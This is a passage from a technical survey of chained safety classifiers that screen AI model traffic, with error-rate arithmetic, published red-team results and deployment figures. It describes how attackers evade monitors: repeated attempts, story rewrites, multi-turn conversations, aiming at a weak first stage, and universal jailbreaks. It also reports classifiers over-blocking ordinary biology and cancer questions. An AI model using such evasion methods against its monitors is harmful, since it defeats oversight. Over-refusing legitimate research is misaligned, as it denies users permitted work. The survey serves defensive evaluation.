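Few studies report enough to compare a chain with the product rule. The table includes two results from earlier sections.

| Detectors | What was counted | Independence predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LlamaFirewall's two scanners | Otherwise successful attacks that pass both | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| Yang's two language-model judges | Dangerous actions that both miss | 1.1% | 5.2% |
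| The word-frequency classifier and Mamba of Majhi and colleagues | Prompts that both misjudge | about 10 | 50 to 90 |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards | Harmless prompts that the chain refuses | 81% | 83% |

The third row comes from the finding that only 23% of the two classifiers' errors overlapped. This is still far more than if the errors were independent, so Majhi and colleagues' description of them as falling on "disjoint inputs" is misleading. Each classifier misjudged around 225 to 250 of the 5,924 prompts, so independent errors would have coincided on only about 10. An overlap of 23% means about 50 prompts if it is a share of one classifier's errors, or 90 if it is a share of all the errors. The classifiers are still different enough to be worth combining.

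The only close match, in the last row, is a coincidence. Overlap between the safeguards' refusals lowered the rate, and interaction between the safeguards in the working chain raised it again.

In the other three cases, joint errors were between 1.4 and about 9 times as common as the product rule predicts. Three cases are too few for a general correction factor, but they suggest that an operator without joint data should treat the product of the miss rates as an optimistic estimate of a block-on-any chain's miss rate.

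The product rule cannot predict the error rate of a cascade with two cut-offs, because that rate depends on how accurate the second stage is on the items that the first stage scores between the cut-offs. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor McKenzie and colleagues show that their detectors err independently. An improvement from combining two detectors shows only that their errors do not overlap completely.

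### What fixed test sets leave out

A fixed test set usually gives an attacker one attempt per request, but real attackers can try again. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 100 attacks as stories. They counted an attempt as successful only if the prompt got past the monitor and the answer was at least as harmful as one from a Gemini model without safety training. An automated search for better rewriting instructions raised the success rate for a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

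The attacking model could also make up to ten attempts and learn from its failures. This worked less well than ten fresh attempts. If every attack had a 20% chance on each attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the time. Some attacks are harder than others, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above the rate for one attempt.

Attackers can also target the weakest part of a chain. In a cascade with two cut-offs, a harmful request gets through if the first stage gives it a low score. This low-compute stage is often easy to fool, as LightGBM's results on new jailbreaks show. An ordinary test set contains few attacks designed to get a low score from that stage.

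Tests on single prompts miss attacks that develop over a conversation. Majhi and colleagues created 500 five-message conversations that began with an academic question and ended with a known harmful prompt. LightGBM flagged at least one message in every conversation, usually by the second, whereas another word-frequency classifier flagged only the last message in 71% of them. LightGBM's result may be inflated because all the conversations followed fixed templates. It could have learned to flag the templates' wording, which harmless academic conversations might share.

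Error rates can also change greatly with the subject. On legal questions, the larger network in Chen's chain wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless items. On a broader Chinese safety benchmark, the same network wrongly flagged 27.0%, and retraining it with some general examples reduced this only to 19.8%.

The amount of work that reaches the later stages also changes. In GuardChain, Mamba received 1.9% of the prompts from familiar sources but 20.3% of those from new ones. A service that planned its computing capacity around the lower figure could be overloaded during a wave of new attacks, when it most needs the later stage. It would then have to delay requests, block them unchecked, or let them through.

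## Figures published from deployed systems

Companies that run classifier chains in live services publish only a few of their error rates. Most published figures are either the share of traffic that a chain flags or the number of successful attacks by paid testers. These figures put some limits on the false-block and miss rates but don't measure either directly.

### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

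Anthropic's first published chain had two classifiers, either of which could block. One read the prompt, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. Both learned from examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, or about 19 conversations. If the classifiers only added refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.23% to 0.59%. The system refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

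In the paper's best-known result, paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions, and did not find one. They were attacking an earlier prototype that refused substantially more requests than the later version, so the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points come from different chains at different operating points.

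By the end of 2025, Anthropic had a new chain. Cunningham and colleagues tested it for a month in a shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the classifiers scored real requests without acting on them. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of requests, and the chain flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, out of a million requests, the second stage would examine about 55,000 and the chain would refuse 500, or about one in 110 of those escalated.

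Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older two-classifier design, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new chain refused 0.05%, about a third less. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025, which suggests a much larger, nearly eightfold improvement. Two intermediate designs refused less than the new chain, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The largest gain is in computation, since the new chain uses 3.5% as much as the older design.

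The 0.05% figure counts both correct refusals and false blocks, so the false-block rate on this traffic was at most about 0.05%. Calculating the actual rate would require labels showing which flagged requests were harmless.

### How Anthropic set the thresholds

Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. This prevented a classifier from looking better at catching attacks just because its threshold was lower. The four complete systems refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, so the WildChat rate somewhat overestimated refusals in production.

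In the first two-stage version, the researchers set only the second stage's threshold to flag at most 0.1% of WildChat. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. Because the chain refuses only what both stages flag, its refusal rate on WildChat could not exceed 0.1%, however low the first stage's threshold was.

The loose first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage and needed about a third as much computation per request as the second stage did. If one run of the second stage is 1 unit of computation, the chain used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per request, 77% of it in the first stage. Replacing the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no computation, and escalating 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to about 0.055 units. This eightfold reduction matches the figure in the paper.

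The probe also takes part in the final decision. For an escalated request, the chain computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are logits, the logarithms of the odds of harm. If the probe gives a request a 90% probability of harm and the classifier gives it 30%, the logits are 2.20 and −0.85, and the final score is 0.83, equivalent to a probability of 70%. Anthropic does not publish its cut-off, but with one of 50% the chain would refuse this request, whereas a block-on-all rule with the same cut-off at both stages would pass it. As in the earlier weighted-sum example, the exact weights matter little, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones in tests on stored attacks.

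Averaging helps most when the two scores contain different information. Cunningham and colleagues ranked about 7,000 stored attack exchanges by each detector's score. The probe's ranking agreed less with the classifier's than the rankings of two text classifiers agreed with each other, and the pair of text classifiers gained less from averaging. The attacks came from testers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. However, the researchers chose the best weights for each pair on these same attacks, which slightly overstates every pair's results. Agreement between rankings of attacks also does not measure how often two detectors block the same harmless exchanges, and the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did.

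### What the red-team counts support

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four successive systems. An attack counted as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table adds 95% intervals, calculated as if the findings were independent random events.

| System | Model it protected | Findings | Queries | Findings per million queries |
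|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Two-stage chain | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

All four intervals overlap widely. If the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, it would do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. The same probability is 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the two-stage chain. The three later systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, and the probability of a combined result at least that good is 4.5%. This is some evidence that the later designs are harder to break than the oldest one, but the counts can't be used to rank the three later designs.

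Even this evidence assumes the campaigns were comparable. The protected models differed, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. Starting with the campaign against the two-stage chain, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. These changes could have made attackers more effective, which would favour the older systems. The intervals are also too narrow, because one tester may send thousands of related queries.

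The most serious findings follow a similar pattern. Four attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, compared with one on the exchange classifier and none on the two later chains. The zero count covers only participants in the reward programme, working under its incentives. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage chain, using automated tools and substantial effort.

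None of these rates is a miss rate. Most queries in such a campaign are failed drafts, so a careful tester who sends few of them gets more findings per query even if the chain is no weaker.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives error rates for the separate stages of a two-stage chain that screens for help with biological weapons. A fast classifier first decides whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides which category in a list of biological threats it belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it.

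| Tier | Task in the test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

Both tiers have to catch dangerous content. If they err independently, their joint recall is 0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.80. The independence assumption hardly matters, because joint recall must be between 0.798 and 0.838 under any dependence. The estimate is only indicative because of how OpenAI obtained the two tiers' recall figures.

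OpenAI set the first tier's threshold so that its recall, the share of all biology content it recognises, was at least 0.95 on examples resembling ordinary traffic. Its recall on dangerous biology could be higher, if such content is easier to recognise than a passing mention of a houseplant, or lower, if users disguise the subject. OpenAI tested the second tier on difficult cases, including borderline questions and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so its recall on more typical dangerous requests is probably higher than 0.838.

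The chain also has several chances to catch a dangerous exchange, because it scans the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. If three scans each caught 80% of dangerous exchanges, 0.8% would escape all three if their misses were independent, and 20% would escape if they all missed the same exchanges. Real scans of one conversation are related, so the rate should lie between these two, but the published figures do not show where. The model's own refusals also stop some dangerous exchanges.

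The precision figures are even harder to transfer to live traffic. From the definitions of recall and precision, a detector's false-flag rate is

F = R × (1 − P) / P × π / (1 − π),

where R is recall, P is precision and π is the harmful share of the test set. For the reasoning monitor this gives 0.457 × π / (1 − π). If half of the difficult examples were dangerous, the monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the others. If a quarter were, it wrongly flagged 15%. OpenAI does not give the share. Since the harmless examples included borderline cases, either rate would be far above the rate on ordinary biology questions.

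OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with the same two monitors and repeated the same figures without new tests, but it added evidence from attacks. Testers on a public platform submitted 277 successful jailbreaks of the model, which OpenAI sorted into six groups. It reviewed ten from each group and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were not harmful. If the 58 examples were independent, catching all of them would put the miss rate below about 5% at 95% confidence. But examples within a group resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to six independent tests than to 58. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI was patching.

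For GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, OpenAI describes a similar pair of tiers for cybersecurity but gives no recall or precision for either. The accompanying test scores measure how often the model itself responds safely.

### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of a false block

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a chain that usually reroutes flagged requests instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cybersecurity part, in which a probe screens all traffic and a separate language model judges whatever the probe flags. The chain combines the two verdicts as in the earlier design. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model, and the user sees a notice. The programming interface for developers still blocks flagged requests by default.

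Anthropic explained in its launch announcement that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal", so it could release the model sooner with classifiers it had deliberately made too cautious. It reported that the classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% of requests, because a session contains many requests and the new classifiers cover more subjects. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

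A milder response makes each false block less harmful, which proportionally lowers the cut-off chosen by weighing false blocks against misses. Suppose the stronger detector from the earlier example, whose harmful scores average 3 standard deviations above its harmless ones, screens 1,000,000 requests in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Suppose also that a miss is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, and a wrongful rerouting is a tenth as bad as a wrongful refusal.

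| Response to a flag | Best cut-off (likelihood ratio) | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Cost to harmless users, in refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse | 9.99 | 11,700 | 232 | 11,700 |
| Reroute | 1.00 | 66,800 | 67 | 6,680 |

Rerouting makes it worthwhile to flag nearly six times as many harmless requests. Misses fall by more than two thirds, and the total burden on harmless users still falls by over 40%. A high rate of false flags therefore doesn't by itself show that a threshold is badly set.

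Rerouting a harmful request still gives the attacker an answer, from a weaker model with its own safeguards, so it prevents only the difference in harm between the two models. The calculation assumes that rerouting prevents as much harm as refusing. If it prevented half as much, the best cut-off would double to 2.00. Anthropic's case depends on the difference between the models being large in the areas that matter. Its tests found that Fable 5 with rerouting performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, and so gave attackers no extra help.

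The system card also contains a figure that resembles recall. In tests that asked the model to exploit software flaws, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%). This rate does not predict performance against attackers, because nobody was trying to evade the classifiers and the attempts covered only 41 different flaws. The classifiers flagged an attempt after 27 turns on average, so a rate for complete tasks can be very high even though the chain lets many individual steps through, some of which may have been harmless on their own.

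### Reports of wrongly flagged research

Anthropic intended many of the false flags. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of requests that they block even though the company knows they are probably harmless. With this margin, a request that slips past the classifiers is more likely to be harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June, it added a new cybersecurity classifier, which it acknowledged would flag more routine programming and debugging.

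Biology was the most extreme case. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes basic questions about cancer being sent to the weaker model. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes an immunologist, Derya Unutmaz, who complained that the word "cancer" alone triggered the safeguards. These reports show that false flags occurred, but they give no rate because they don't count the harmless questions that went through.

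In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on a more detailed list of permitted subjects, and biology fallbacks (rerouted requests) fell by about 85% in its tests. Raising a threshold could produce the same fall without improving the classifier, but would cause more misses. Anthropic says the new version distinguishes harmless from risky questions better and still generally flags the risky ones. It published no recall figures from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from a better ROC curve and how much from a different point on the old one.

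Averages also don't show which users are affected most. An answer from Opus may be almost as good for someone with one question about a blood test, but a virologist is rerouted repeatedly. Even after the August change, Anthropic described the model as not yet usable for professional biology research. According to its later help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same message may then trigger the classifier again. Files and search results can also trigger it, so a user may be rerouted because of text that someone else wrote.

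Rerouting is mild only if people know about it. Fable 5 at first had hidden safeguards against use in developing rival AI models, for which Anthropic apologised within days (WinBuzzer, 2026). Anthropic then made those requests fall back visibly too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the classifiers refused or rerouted their test prompts, including every task in one programming benchmark. Scores that include rerouted prompts partly measure Opus's performance.

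With GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI switched users to a less capable model when their activity looked suspicious. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it stopped doing so and began blocking single messages for some customers, alongside measures against accounts. A downgrade based on a user's overall behaviour affects all of that person's later requests, most of which may be harmless, so it can do more harm than one refused message. The harm from a false flag depends on how long the response lasts as well as how severe it is.

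Companies can also vary the cut-off by user. Anthropic uses "account trust signals" to reduce false positives for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Trusted accounts have a lower base rate of harmful requests, so under the cost rule the classifier should require stronger evidence before it acts.

### Apple's threshold of thirty matches

Apple faced the opposite problem, because a false flag could have led to a police investigation. In August 2021, it announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photographs people uploaded to its iCloud storage service. A neural network on the phone would turn each photograph into a short code called a hash, and the system would compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about an account's matches until they reached a set number. It could then decrypt versions of the matching images, check them with a second kind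 of hash and pass them to a human reviewer. If the reviewer confirmed the match, Apple would close the account and report it.

In its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021), Apple set the initial threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. It assumed a pessimistic error rate for a single image and calculated how many matches were needed to meet that target, rather than tuning the threshold on data.

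An invented case shows how quickly the probability falls. Suppose one innocent photograph in a million matches by mistake, and an account holds a million photographs. The expected number of false matches is one. If the errors are independent, the number of matches follows a Poisson distribution:

| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.37% |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million |
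| 14 | 1 in 220 billion |
| 15 | 1 in 3 trillion |

A threshold of 15 matches would meet the target in this case, and a threshold of 30 would still meet it if false matches were more than five times as common. In Apple's own tests, the hash produced three false matches in 100 million photos, so the company had a wide margin for ordinary errors.

The calculation fails if errors are correlated. For example, thirty nearly identical pictures of one scene could all match the same database entry, so one coincidence would be enough to reach the threshold. Errors can also be caused deliberately. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had produced pairs of different images with the same hash, which tests on ordinary photographs could not have ruled out. The second hash and the human reviewer were meant to catch such cases.

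Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so the one-in-a-trillion target was calculated but never tested on live accounts. Critics mainly objected that governments would demand searches for other kinds of image, not that the error rate was too high.

### Why production miss rates are largely unknown

Companies can estimate false blocks from their own reviews of flagged requests and from user complaints. Users don't complain about misses, and reviewers who see only flagged requests never find them. Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias, which arises when only patients who test positive get the more thorough examination that would show whether they are ill.

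In the running example, one detector flags 20,780 of a day's 1,000,000 requests, and reviewers would find that 800 of them are harmful. The detector also misses 200 harmful requests, so its recall is 80%. If it had missed 2,000, its recall would be 29%, but the flagged requests could be exactly the same. Anyone who calculated recall from the reviewed requests alone would get 100% in both cases.

One can estimate the number of misses by labeling a random sample of the 979,220 requests that the detector passed and multiplying the share of harmful requests in the sample by 979,220. The table shows typical results, with 95% intervals.

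| Passed requests labelled | Harmful ones found | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | unknown | unknown |
| 10,000 | 2 | 196 (24 to 707) | 80% (53% to 97%) |
| 100,000 | 20 | 196 (120 to 302) | 80% (73% to 87%) |

Labeling 10,000 passed requests still leaves recall very uncertain, because only about one in 5,000 is harmful, and a sample of that size has a 13% chance of containing none. The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If reviewers wrongly called one harmless request in 1,000 harmful, a sample of 100,000 would produce about 100 wrongly labeled requests along with the 20 that are really harmful. A second, more careful review of those 120 would remove most of the error with little extra work.

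An operator can sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose that 2% of the passed requests scored just below the threshold, and that this group of 19,584 contains 150 of the 200 misses. A sample of 5,000 from the group would find about 38 harmful requests. Each group needs its own multiplier, and multiplying 38 by 19,584 / 5,000 gives an estimate of 149 misses. Another 5,000 labels from the remaining 959,636 requests would most likely find no misses, but that result would be compatible with as many as 575. The extra sampling therefore measures misses near the threshold well, but leaves almost all the uncertainty about requests that the detector confidently passed, which would include those from a successful attack on the detector.

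Operators can label fewer requests by running a second detector and estimating the total number of harmful requests from how many both catch, but this tends to undercount misses because detectors tend to miss the same requests. Suppose each detector catches 800 of 1,000 harmful requests. If their misses were independent, they would have 640 catches in common, and the estimate would be correct at 800 × 800 / 640, or 1,000. With a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, they would have 688 catches in common, and the same formula would give 930. Together they would have caught 912, so the operator would conclude that 18 requests had escaped both, when the true number was 88.

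A second detector is more useful for checking an early stage. In Anthropic's newer chain, 94.5% of requests never reach the second classifier. Sending it a random 1% of these would add 9,450 checks per million requests to the 55,000 it already makes, a 17% increase. Operators could then estimate how many of the requests passed by the probe would have scored highly on the second classifier. These checks would not reveal harmful requests that both miss, so people would still have to label some of the traffic.

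All of these checks require the company to keep requests that looked harmless when they arrived. For Fable 5 and other models of similar capability, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic, including business customers' traffic, partly to find new attacks and false positives. OpenAI screens the outputs of some business customers without storing them, so it cannot later label a sample of what its monitors passed.
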